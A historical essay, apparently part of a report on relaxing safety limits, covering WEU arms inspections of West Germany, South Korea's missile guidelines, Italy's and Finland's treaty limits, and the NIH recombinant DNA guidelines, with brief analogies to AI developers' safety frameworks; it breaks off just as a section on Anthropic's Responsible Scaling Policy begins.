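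France had the strongest interest in inspecting West Germany, yet it alone kept the convention from taking effect. In August 1963 the French delegation nevertheless drafted a statement for the Council stressing the importance of bringing the convention into force. According to CVCE, the British, who had ratified the convention, suggested deleting that passage.

The lack of power to make surprise visits to private factories weakened the inspections but didn't make them worthless. A shipyard can't hide a half-built destroyer in five working days, though small components, chemicals and papers are easier to hide. The Labour MP William Warbey therefore went too far when he asked in May 1960 whether, without that power, the whole business was "just a farce" (Hansard, 1960). Having to ask permission also gave the hosts a say in what the inspectors saw. After an exercise in French factories in spring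 1958, the Agency reported that relations had been very friendly, but only because it had accepted the limits set by the French authorities.

By 1975 at least one senior inspector had come to see short notice as a problem. That May the French aerospace company SNIAS had less than 24 hours' warning of a visit. The head of the Agency's inspection division wrote that such short notice should not be given again, because it had affected the preparation of the production figures.

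### What France and Britain kept closed

The Council's power to limit French atomic weapons would begin only when France started effective production of them on the mainland. The Agency wanted to hire a nuclear expert to prepare for that. In April 1959 the French government called this unnecessary and premature, but every other delegation thought it was justified.

The treaty let the Council decide by simple majority questions that the Agency submitted, so the other members should have been able to outvote France. Hughes Hallett had heard a rumour that somebody was arguing that the majority rule did not cover staffing questions. In the second part of the debate (Hansard, 1959), the minister Robert Allan called this "a very nice legal problem" and promised to look into it again.

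The post stayed empty. In December 1962 a minister told Parliament that the Agency had no experts in nuclear weapons and delivery systems (Hansard). The annual report by the Agency for the Control of Armaments (1963) was the first with a section on atomic weapons, and it also noted the lack of a qualified expert. The report for 1967 noted the same lack.

France also refused to let the Council limit or inspect its atomic weapons. In 1961 it argued that circumstances had changed since 1954, because the United States now kept atomic weapons on the continent outside the WEU's control. It said any limits would in practice apply to France alone. The British delegation replied that the Council would still have the authority to set limits once production began.

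The French refusal put the German promise at some risk. In October 1963 the French ambassador in London sent home a telegram about an article in *The Times*. According to CVCE, it raised the possibility that West Germany might cite France's behaviour as a reason to stop meeting its own obligations. West Germany never did so.

In 1967 the same ambassador promised inspectors every facility except for atomic weapons. France came to apply that exception to equipment that was not itself nuclear. During the 1975 visit it refused to show inspectors the Pluton missile, part of its tactical nuclear forces. By January 1979 it was opposing inspection of a unit with nuclear delivery systems, although inspectors regularly saw similar equipment in other countries.

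In 1962 British officials said they had no legal duty to open their nuclear storage sites on the mainland to inspectors, because the sites had been set up within NATO and only NATO could inspect them. Raflik thinks this argument greatly reduced the checks on the sites.

Inspectors sometimes found items that governments had not declared. By December 1970 they had found undeclared Mirage V aircraft in France, some meant for Argentina and others for Israel that a French embargo had kept from delivery. France may have had an argument for leaving them out, because the controls, as Raflik notes, covered stocks for members' own armies and not goods made for export.

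### What the inspectors found in West Germany

Allan told MPs that the Agency had checked stocks at 22 depots and 11 arms factories in 1958. The Agency searched for forbidden production in West Germany a few industries at a time, looking at warships and guided missiles in 1957 and 1958 and concentrating on aircraft in 1959. It found no breach of the treaty.

In May 1960, another minister, David Ormsby-Gore, told Parliament that the Agency had found no production of any of the forbidden weapons, including atomic weapons. He said it was "a little difficult" to devise a system for inspecting atomic weapons because the Agency had confirmed that nobody was making them. This reasoning was circular. The Agency had no nuclear specialists, so its confirmation cannot have rested on expert inspection.

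The British government was franker in Hansard (1968), where Fred Mulley said that the Agency was not then carrying out controls on atomic weapons. The Council's summary of the years 1966 to 1971 said that both atomic and biological weapons were still outside its controls. Of the three kinds of weapon, inspectors could check only chemical weapons, which the Council had added to the director's instructions in May 1960.

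Meanwhile, the Council kept shortening the list of other forbidden weapons. The consolidated treaty in CVCE (2003) shows that, besides the relaxations described earlier, the Council amended the warship paragraph in 1968 and the missile paragraph in 1968 and 1971. Article 2 did not require a clean report from the inspectors before any of these changes.

By the early 1980s the checks on production relied heavily on paperwork. The Agency for the Control of Armaments' *Rapport d'activité de l'Agence pendant l'année de contrôle 1982* (1983) again concluded from documents that no country was making weapons it had promised not to make. In 1981 the British Foreign Office had proposed less frequent inspections to save money.

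Raflik concludes that, measured against its original mission, the Agency succeeded in one area, restoring trust between France and West Germany. She notes that most of the conflicts within it came from rivalry between France and Britain. The French had feared that West Germany would build too large an army, but West Germany did not finish assembling its planned 12 divisions until the end of 1963.

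Some of this trust would probably have grown without inspectors, because slow German rearmament was itself reassuring. But the yearly exchange of figures gave French officials firmer evidence than their impressions. Hughes Hallett, despite his complaints, told MPs that the members knew far more about one another's forces than independent states ever had.

### Where the assurance came from

For conventional weapons, the Agency's contribution is hard to separate from NATO's. The Agency checked declared stocks against NATO's figures, and NATO inspected the forces under its own command. An allied headquarters that planned around German ships and aircraft was likely to notice any that did not belong. The factory visits checked whether industry was making weapons that had not yet reached the forces, which NATO did not do.

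Almost all the assurance about atomic weapons came from other sources. Allan said West Germany could get nuclear fuel only from Britain, the United States or Euratom, and that all three could inspect how it was used. He thought nobody could hide the vast installations and electricity supply needed to make a bomb. West Germany was receiving missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but NATO's Supreme Commander kept the warheads under his personal control. By 1968, according to Mulley, Euratom safeguards covered all West German nuclear activities.

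Allan was defending his government's policy, and he was too confident about concealment. Hughes Hallett warned that any country with reactors could prepare for large-scale production long before its first test explosion, though he believed the West German government was keeping its word. Allan's points about fuel and warheads were stronger, because they did not depend on West Germany acting in good faith.

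None of these controls dealt well with a bomb made abroad. France, West Germany and Italy agreed to cooperate in November 1957, and the WEU heard about it only afterwards. On the day they signed, the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, discussed nuclear cooperation with his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, without mentioning the agreement. In 1959 Warbey asked what would prevent West Germany from making nuclear weapons jointly with France. Allan answered that the Agency would find out by controlling the level of French stocks, but France then refused to allow this control.

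Allied troops gave a different kind of assurance by offering protection if the promise failed. In Protocol II, Britain agreed to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the mainland, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most members except in an acute overseas emergency. When Britain decided in 1957 to withdraw forces, France asked the Agency to watch for members falling below their agreed levels as well as exceeding them. France had become more worried about Britain leaving than about German strength, which suggests that the troops mattered to France at least as much as the inspections did.

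In the 1960 exchange, the Labour MP Denis Healey argued that arms control was pointless unless it was completely effective, whether the country under inspection was a friend or an enemy. Ormsby-Gore thought an ally needed different controls from an opponent. The Agency's history mostly supports Ormsby-Gore. Incomplete inspection was useful to governments that already had troops in West Germany, supplied its nuclear fuel and kept custody of the warheads. Without those advantages, 20 experts who announced their visits would have offered little protection against a government that meant to cheat.

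## South Korea, Italy and Finland: arms limits that needed outside consent to change

The Council that relaxed West Germany's arms limits decided by a two-thirds vote, so no single member could block a change. South Korea needed only the United States' consent to build longer-range missiles. Italy and Finland, which had fought alongside Germany in the Second World War, signed peace treaties in 1947 that limited their armed forces. To change those limits, they needed the agreement of the other signatories or of the United Nations Security Council, and the Soviet Union could block a change either way.

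The United States ended its limits on South Korean missiles in 2021, after loosening them four times. Western governments released Italy from its arms limits in 1951 without waiting for Soviet consent. Finland declared most of its own limits void in 1990.

### South Korea's missile guidelines

In 1979 South Korea agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms in exchange for American technology to develop them (Defense News, *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits*, 2021). South Korea had run a nuclear weapons programme until the mid-1970s. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020), the limits were mainly meant to build confidence that it could not make a missile suited to carrying a nuclear warhead.

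The United States had a claim to a say in any change to South Korea's missile limits, as West Germany's allies did over West Germany's limits. On paper the South Korean limits looked like self-restraint, because they applied only to the country's own missiles, but the two governments had recorded them in a classified understanding. South Korea had good reasons to respect the American claim. It relied on American surveillance of North Korea, and an American general would command the two allies' combined forces in a war. Dropping the guidelines unilaterally would have put this military cooperation at risk, as well as South Korea's supply of missile technology.

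The two governments revised the guidelines four times before ending them.

| Date | Limit on ballistic missiles afterwards | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | South Korea joined an international missile-control group |
| October 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, 500 km with 1 tonne, or 300 km with 2 tonnes | North Korean attacks in 2010 |
| Autumn 2017 | 800 km with any payload | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
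| 28 July 2020 | No change, but space rockets could use solid fuel | South Korean plans for surveillance satellites |
| 21 May 2021 | None | A summit of the two presidents |

Most of these dates and terms come from Yang, in *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges*. The 2012 scale of ranges and payloads comes from Asia Business Daily's *The First Ballistic Missile Secretly Developed by the U.S., ‘Baekgom’*, and Janes gives the day of the termination. Sources disagree on two dates. Defense News puts the first revision in 1997, but the Carnegie Endowment also dates it to 2001. Yang dates the 2017 change to November, but China Daily (2020) dates it to September.

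According to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*, the 2001 revision required South Korea to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that try to stop missile technology from spreading. The new limit matched the range and payload at which the group's strictest controls begin.

In 2010 a North Korean torpedo sank a South Korean warship, and North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. President Lee Myung-bak's government then asked the United States to allow longer-range missiles so that South Korea could strike back by itself. In 2012 the United States agreed to a range of 800 kilometres, enough to reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. South Korean negotiators had at times hoped for 1,000 kilometres.

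The 2017 revision removed the payload limit, which also weakened the remaining range limit, because a missile built for a heavy warhead flies farther with a light one. South Korea began testing the Hyunmoo-4 in 2020, reportedly with a payload of 2,000 kilograms over 800 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment points out that with half that load it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres. The range limit still kept South Korea from openly deploying a longer-range missile, but South Korea already had the ability to make one. Whenever two quantities are linked, removing the limit on one weakens the limit on the other. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI model, for instance, would lose some of its force if the developer could use unlimited computing power to run the model.

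The guidelines also held back civilian space rockets, because a large solid-fuel rocket can serve as a missile and needs much less preparation before launch than a liquid-fuel one. In 2020 South Korea wanted cheap launches for satellites that would watch North Korea. Kim Hyun-chong, the deputy national security adviser, compared putting a small satellite on a liquid-fuel rocket to delivering a dish of noodles by ten-ton truck. After nine months of negotiation, the United States agreed to lift the restriction on solid fuel. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* reports that some space restrictions remained, including a ban on converting liquid-fuel engines to military use.

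Kim also said that the range limit would be "resolved in due time", the Arms Control Association reported, and it was resolved ten months later. Yang described the end of the guidelines as the return of South Korea's "missile sovereignty". Earlier revisions had mostly been justified by a particular military need, but the argument was now about the country's standing, as it had been for West Germany by 1984.

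The first revision took more than twenty years, but the other three and the termination all came within about nine years. In 1979 North Korea had not yet flight-tested its first Scud, and South Korea was seeking longer-range missiles than its neighbour was. In 2017 North Korea tested an intercontinental missile. A better-armed South Korea had become more useful to the United States, which could agree to changes without persuading any other government. There is little direct evidence of American motives, since most accounts focus on why South Korea asked rather than why the United States consented. Still, the timing fits a change in American interests better than it fits the disappearance of the original danger. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2020 that South Koreans were again debating whether to seek nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted American protection.

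Only South Korea and the United States had a say in the guidelines, although the missiles could affect China and Japan as well as North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis warned that South Korea's neighbours might misread its intentions, and urged the two allies to review the guidelines together every three or six months. It also judged that South Korea was not seeking further changes, but the guidelines were scrapped nine months later.

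### Italy and the Soviet veto

Under Article 46 of Italy's peace treaty, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the military clauses "shall remain in force until modified in whole or in part by agreement". Italy had to reach that agreement with the Allied and Associated Powers, the former enemies that had signed the treaty, until it joined the United Nations, and with the Security Council after that.

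The treaty's preamble anticipated that Italy would join the United Nations. But new members needed the Security Council's approval, and Italy's application had been vetoed four times by September 1951, according to the Truman Library's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (1951). Italy therefore could not take its case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any change anyway. The Soviet Union was also one of the Allied Powers, so the treaty gave Italy no way to avoid needing Soviet consent.

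By this time Italy belonged to NATO, and its allies wanted it to contribute more to their defence. The Press' *U.S. Treaty with Italy* (1951) quotes President Truman's complaint that the treaty placed "unnecessary shackles" on Italian efforts. On 13 September 1951 the American, British and French foreign ministers agreed on a way to remove these restrictions. Byington explained the plan to an Italian diplomat that day for the State Department, and his *Memorandum of Conversation* calls it "de facto revision". The three governments would publish a declaration in Italy's favour. Italy would then ask the treaty's signatories to release it from the restrictions, and each would reply separately.

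Italy's request, like Adenauer's offer three years later, was not spontaneous. American officials and Italian diplomats worked on the draft in Washington. The Truman Library's minutes show that Britain and France would allow the declaration to be issued only if Italy promised not to change the substance of the agreed request.

According to the US State Department's *The United States Delegation at the Seventh Session*, Alcide De Gasperi, the Italian prime minister, feared that the draft declaration's phrase "without prejudice to rights of third parties" might leave Italy to face the Soviet Union alone. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, answered that the phrase also covered friendly signatories, because the three powers had no right to speak for them. On 24 September De Gasperi said he would still prefer to delete it, but the French objected and he accepted the draft as it stood.

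In a declaration published on 26 September, the three governments blamed "an unjustifiable veto" for keeping Italy out of the United Nations, according to the State Department. In October Acheson suggested in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Italy* that the friendly signatories meet to show unity against Soviet opposition. The French preferred something less formal, and the American ambassador in London expected the British to object too.

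Italy sent its request on 8 December. In its letter to London, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1952), Italy argued that it had signed the treaty on the assumption that it would join the United Nations as an equal, and that this assumption had failed. Italy used this argument to ask for a release, whereas Adenauer later claimed that changed circumstances could free West Germany.

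Anthony Eden replied on 21 December that Italy was "released from its obligations to His Majesty's Government" under Articles 46 to 70. This released Italy only from what it owed Britain. According to Slovaronline's *peace treaty of 1947*, an online reference article, ten signatories besides the three powers supported the release, but the Soviet Union and its allies remained opposed. Italy was therefore still formally bound to them.

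That made little practical difference. The states that had released Italy were also its military allies, and the Soviet Union could not enforce the limits without confronting them. The veto was meant to keep the limits in place, but the other signatories responded by acting without the state that held it. The Western governments avoided this problem in their 1954 rule for West Germany by giving votes only to one another.

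The governments that released Italy from its arms limits wanted its army for their own alliance, and the Soviet Union had the most to fear from that army. The veto stood in the way of a reasonable change, but it was also the only power to refuse held by a state that did not stand to gain. Eden's narrow wording at least preserved the principle that each signatory could give up only its own rights.

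### Finland stops asking

Finland's peace treaty had a matching clause, Article 22. According to Ritvanen (2017), *Komissarov olisi kääntynyt haudassaan*, Britain had demanded the military limits because it counted Finland as part of the Soviet sphere of influence. The treaty banned nuclear weapons, missiles and influence mines, and barred Finland from buying German arms.

For decades Finland loosened the limits without using Article 22. It asked only the two main signatories, Britain and the Soviet Union, to agree to a more generous reading of the text. They let it buy defensive missiles in the early 1960s, after long negotiations, and influence mines in the early 1980s. In 1987 President Mauno Koivisto went further and, without consulting either government, allowed the import of a German civilian aircraft, which the treaty prohibited. Uutela (2017), in *Operaatio Pax*, regards this as a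 turning point, though the aircraft was of little importance.

In November 1989 the Finnish defence ministry, which wanted to buy German and Japanese equipment, proposed relaxing the treaty again, but still recommended getting British and Soviet consent. By April 1990 German unification was approaching, and René Nyberg, a foreign ministry official, thought it unreasonable that Finland's limits should outlast Germany's. Article 22 allowed changes by agreement with either the other signatories or the Security Council, and he disliked both options. The ten other signatories were a varied group that included India, South Africa, Australia and Soviet Ukraine, while in the Security Council Britain and the Soviet Union each had a veto. Nyberg suggested another exchange of letters with the British and Soviet governments instead.

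By early September the ministry had dropped that idea as needlessly cumbersome. Finland would decide alone and inform the two governments a few days beforehand. Koivisto later said the plan had horrified him and he had wanted to reject it at once. He accepted it because it spared Finland international negotiations about what German unification meant for the treaty.

On 4 September, without telling his foreign ministry, Koivisto had an aide contact the head of the KGB in Helsinki to find out how the Soviet Union would react to the plan. He had inherited this back channel from his predecessor. Four days later an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev answered that the Soviet leader knew of the plan and viewed it favourably. When the two presidents met in Helsinki on 9 September, neither brought the matter up, and Koivisto took Gorbachev's silence as consent.

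Finnish ambassadors informed London and Moscow on 17 September. On 21 September the government declared that the treaty's military limits, except for the ban on nuclear weapons, had lost their meaning.

Neither Britain nor the Soviet Union tried to reverse the decision, and Finland 100's *Important dates*, a chronology of Finnish history, says that neither opposed it. But the diplomatic papers Ritvanen used show that both disliked the method. British officials agreed that Finland should be free of the limits but worried about setting a precedent for abandoning a treaty. Åke Wihtol, a senior Finnish diplomat, told the British ambassador that Finland did not need to follow the treaty's procedure, because the decision was a political act and Finland was not looking for a legal basis. Charles Powell, the British prime minister's adviser, wrote "Unusually forward of the Finns" in the margin of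 a memo.

The Soviet foreign ministry pressed harder. Its deputy minister, Yuli Kvitsinsky, said that German unification had no effect on Finland's treaty and that Finland should have consulted the other parties first. At talks in Moscow in October, he asked Finland to confirm that its forces would stay within the old ceilings. He also asked why the Finnish statement ruled out only acquiring nuclear weapons, and asked about testing them for another country. West Germany's 1954 promise had a similar gap, since it did not cover bombs made abroad.

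In November his ministry sent a formal note asking for assurances. The two countries' foreign ministers then agreed that a Finnish reply would close the matter, according to Kansikas's *Dismantling the Soviet Security System* (2017). The KGB's representative in Helsinki thought the ministry had probably never asked Gorbachev's opinion.

Finland had good reason to expect no punishment. The British ambassador noted that Britain and the Soviet Union had both overlooked breaches of the treaty many times. Gorbachev was occupied with a failing economy. Italy, Hungary and Romania had long since joined military alliances, which made their own 1947 limits ineffective. The British Foreign Office thought Finland was the only defeated country still observing its limits.

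Yet Koivisto had sounded out Moscow, the one government that could have caused Finland serious trouble over the decision. Finland skipped the formal procedure after learning that Gorbachev would not object, and the other signatories had no say. In October, Koivisto's aide told the KGB that Finland would have proceeded differently if Moscow had reacted badly. The aide was trying to calm the Soviet side and may have exaggerated, but the president's caution in September makes the claim believable.

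Finland had also accepted the nuclear ban by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, so the ban did not depend on the peace treaty alone. On the other limits, Kvitsinsky worried mainly about the example Finland had set, and he warned the Finns in October that precedents mattered. In early November, Austria annulled outdated parts of its own 1955 treaty.

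## Recombinant DNA: from a scientists' moratorium to a government committee

Other states had a say in relaxing the arms limits on West Germany, South Korea, Italy and Finland. In 1974, by contrast, a group of American biologists put a limit on their own research that they could have dropped at any time. Within two years, the decision about whether to relax the limit had passed to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that paid for most of the work.

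In recombinant DNA work, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides. Biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, cancer or antibiotic resistance.

### The scientists' pause

Researchers at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger of recombinant DNA research. The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. In July 1974 its members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in which they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would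 link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or in other viruses.

The letter acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold back some worthwhile experiments. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The letter named nobody to decide when that had happened, and nobody could punish a scientist who went ahead. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. The letter's call for an international meeting early the next year probably helped, because it meant nobody was being asked to wait indefinitely.

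About 150 people came to that meeting in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They included 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg had called for the pause, and he also chaired the committee that organised the meeting to decide whether to end it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. They wrote that the safeguards should be strictest at first and change as methods improved and people learned more about the risks. A few experiments would still have to wait, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

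The conference could only urge scientists to follow its advice until national bodies wrote their own codes. The United States already had such a body, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the 1974 letter had requested. The committee first met the day after Asilomar and finished its draft guidelines in December 1975. Its chairman telephoned the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, with the news. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he later heard the chairman had returned to his colleagues with drooping shoulders and told them the director wanted a public hearing. The NIH held the hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

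### What the 1976 guidelines required

The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations in many cases. Fredrickson's explanation of them, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), describes several bans. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain cancer viruses. They could not transfer genes for potent toxins, including snake and insect venoms, or spread drug resistance in ways that might undermine medical treatment. They also could not deliberately release an altered organism into the environment.

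The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a grade of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a grade of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment relied on organisms that were unlikely to survive outside it. The usual host was K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that laboratories had kept for decades. The descriptions below draw on the NIH's statement and on *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, which Talbot, an NIH official, published in 1983.

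| Grade | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 with approved carriers for the foreign DNA |
| EK2 | A weakened system with at most a one in 100 million chance of survival in nature |
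| EK3 | A weakened system whose safety further tests had confirmed |

A researcher could often trade one kind of containment for the other. Work with plant virus DNA, for example, needed either P3 with EK1 or P2 with EK2. But no EK3 system existed yet, and Fredrickson acknowledged that experiments requiring one were in effect under a moratorium.

The guidelines also allowed exceptions. They banned cultures of more than 10 litres if the organisms were known to make harmful products, but the committee could approve particular experiments that used special equipment. A researcher who had shown that a copied piece of DNA contained no harmful genes could ask the NIH for a lower grade of containment. Researchers could raise the grade on their own judgement, but both their institution and the NIH had to review and approve any reduction.

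### A procedure for changing the rules

The NIH promised to revise the guidelines often but did not specify how. Fredrickson writes that they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

The first revision took almost two years. The committee began work in January 1977, and the NIH published a draft that September and held a hearing in December. In July 1978 it published another draft, which ran to 136 pages with its supporting documents, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. It received 170 responses. The general counsel of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, the NIH's parent department, chaired a further hearing in September. The NIH issued the new guidelines on 22 December 1978, and they included a standing procedure for later changes:

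1. Anyone could propose a change to the NIH.
2. The NIH published the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a committee meeting.
3. The committee considered written comments and heard members of the public at an open meeting, then voted on whether to recommend the change.
4. The NIH director made the final decision and published it. From June 1981 the director of one of the NIH's institutes, which dealt with allergy and infectious diseases, had this power instead.

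The existing rule stayed in force until the director changed it. The committee's vote was only advisory, whereas the 1954 treaty had required the WEU Council's approval. Researchers needed permission from an official they did not control, but the government could act without anyone else's consent.

With a procedure in place, changes came quickly. Talbot counts a revision about every three months from December 1978 to August 1982.

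### What the NIH relaxed, and on what evidence

The main relaxations come from Talbot and from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress.

| Date | Relaxation |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general; exemption for those the NIH considered least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers now had to notify only a local committee |
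| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for more kinds of host cell; further changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A simplified text, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The 1978 changes had the clearest scientific basis. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Other meetings examined viruses and plant diseases.

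Talbot says that risk-assessment experiments funded by the NIH provided part of the support for the later changes, but he does not say which results supported which relaxations. The NIH adopted its final plan for such experiments in September 1979 and held a workshop on risk assessment in April 1980. The plan can therefore have contributed little to the January 1980 relaxation, which was probably based more on the earlier agreement about K-12. The 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees, which supervised the research at each institution.

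Johnson estimates that about 80 percent of all studies used K-12, so the NIH probably freed around four fifths of studies from the guidelines with that exemption in July 1981. The share would be higher if it included studies exempted for using other hosts, and lower if it left out K-12 studies still under special rules, such as those on large cultures. The remaining fifth may have carried most of the risk.

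### The NIH as funder and rule-maker

An agency that pays for research wants it to succeed, which gives it a reason to relax limits too early. Fredrickson himself described the NIH as a "broker" between molecular biologists and the public. This worry is stronger for AI developers that revise their own safety frameworks.

Scientists followed the guidelines out of professional obligation and for fear of losing NIH funds, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because he thought a law would be inflexible. The 1978 revision reduced the NIH's control over the process by letting the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare appoint the committee's members, but the NIH still made the final decision.

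The committee also had close ties to the research it regulated. It began with 14 members, all scientists, and the NIH deliberately chose some from fields active in recombinant DNA research. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter and was doing such research, chaired the group that wrote the first draft. In April 1976 he argued for lower containment of some DNA from cold-blooded animals. The committee voted eight to four to recommend a reduction, and Fredrickson accepted it.

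But the director sometimes overruled the insiders, and the insiders were sometimes the stricter side. The committee's draft would have allowed the release of altered organisms after enough testing, but Fredrickson banned release outright. He later regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. He thought the committee's narrow membership had made the rules too strict.

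The committee asked for members from outside science, and in 1976 it gained a professor of government and a bioethicist. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Local biosafety committees had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. These changes made it harder for researchers to decide matters among themselves, though scientists could still outvote the public members.

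Private companies were largely outside the system. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have regulated private research, but none reached the floor of either house. The NIH added a procedure for voluntary compliance in January 1980, and 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with it by 1983. Some firms also asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit to make insulin, growth hormone and other products, and the NIH approved their requests. Firms had commercial reasons to cooperate, but those without NIH funding could refuse without losing a grant.

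Genentech designed its research to avoid the rules. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Genentech's Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, arranged in February 1977 to have a synthetic gene made instead. This also removed much of the hazard, because a synthetic gene did not contain the unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA that the guidelines were mainly written to control.

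Local governments could regulate the research even though Congress had not. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a former mayor with a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer and a social worker. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

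Unlike the NIH committee, the Cambridge board was an outside authority, because its members had no stake in the research or its funding. The board showed that lay people can reach a workable decision on a technical subject if they have enough time and can question experts. Other towns also made the guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the rules, but the Cambridge restrictions stayed close to the national ones.

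The federal arrangement has lasted, and there is still no federal regulation. *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, a 2020 article, says that an institution receiving any federal money for recombinant DNA work must follow the guidelines in all such work, including privately funded projects.

### Evidence or pressure

There was plenty of pressure to relax the rules. Researchers disliked having to get NIH approval for every change to a project. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a 2025 history, describes coordinated efforts by the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization to loosen the American guidelines. The 1978 revision adopted most of the recommendations from a joint meeting at Ascot, in England. It also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, whereas some commentators in 1976 had wanted scientists to show that the danger was minimal. Evidence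 about the K-12 strain of *E. coli* could inform the decision to shift the burden of proof but could not settle it, because that decision is a policy choice.

Opponents of the research also put pressure on the NIH, filing two lawsuits against it in May 1977. One sought to stop all recombinant DNA research, and the other to block a risk-assessment study. A court rejected the second suit in March 1978. If that suit had succeeded, it would have prevented a study whose results might have supported either side.

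The clearest test of the committee's independence came in 1981, when David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group opposed making them voluntary. In December the NIH published two alternatives for comment, one the committee had developed from Baltimore's ideas and one from Susan Gottesman, the working group's chair. Gottesman's version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee chose it over its own earlier proposal by 17 votes to 3.

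On balance, the relaxations followed the evidence, but politics and procedure had more influence on their timing. The Falmouth experts reached their conclusion 18 months before the NIH acted on it. A committee that gave researchers whatever they wanted would have moved faster in 1977 and gone further in 1982. Later experience also supports the decisions. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work had proved generally safe by 1982, and the committee's original task was winding down.

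### What small experiments could reveal

For the feared disaster to happen, an altered bacterium would have to escape, survive, spread or pass on its genes, and then do harm. Researchers could study most of these steps separately, without risking the whole sequence. They already knew that K-12 did not usually settle in the human bowel, even after large doses. They could also measure how often a weakened strain survived.

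The NIH calculated that if an altered strain started as 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one part in a million after 207 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour. Harm was still possible, because a dying bacterium could pass its DNA to another cell.

The guidelines allowed research into the danger. In 1976 Fredrickson said that the NIH should support experiments, under maximum containment, to find out whether foreign genes could make a host harmful. If the guidelines had banned these experiments, researchers could not have gathered the evidence needed to revise the limit.

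The results were widely useful because most laboratories used the same host. They also applied to larger cultures in one important respect, since a thousand litres contain the same organism as one. A small AI model is a weaker guide to a large one, because a dangerous ability may appear only in the larger system. Even in biology, Berg and colleagues thought large operations riskier than equivalent small ones, and wanted more research on infection and survival before industry adopted the technique.

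Talbot could cite more than ten years of work and millions of altered clones without a demonstrated hazard. Much of that work was done under containment, so the record alone could not show that containment was unnecessary. It also provided little evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately released an altered organism, a question that drew more attention in the early 1980s.

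## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a developer changing its own rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept the power to relax its own limits, unlike the biologists whose limits came under the NIH's control. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times.

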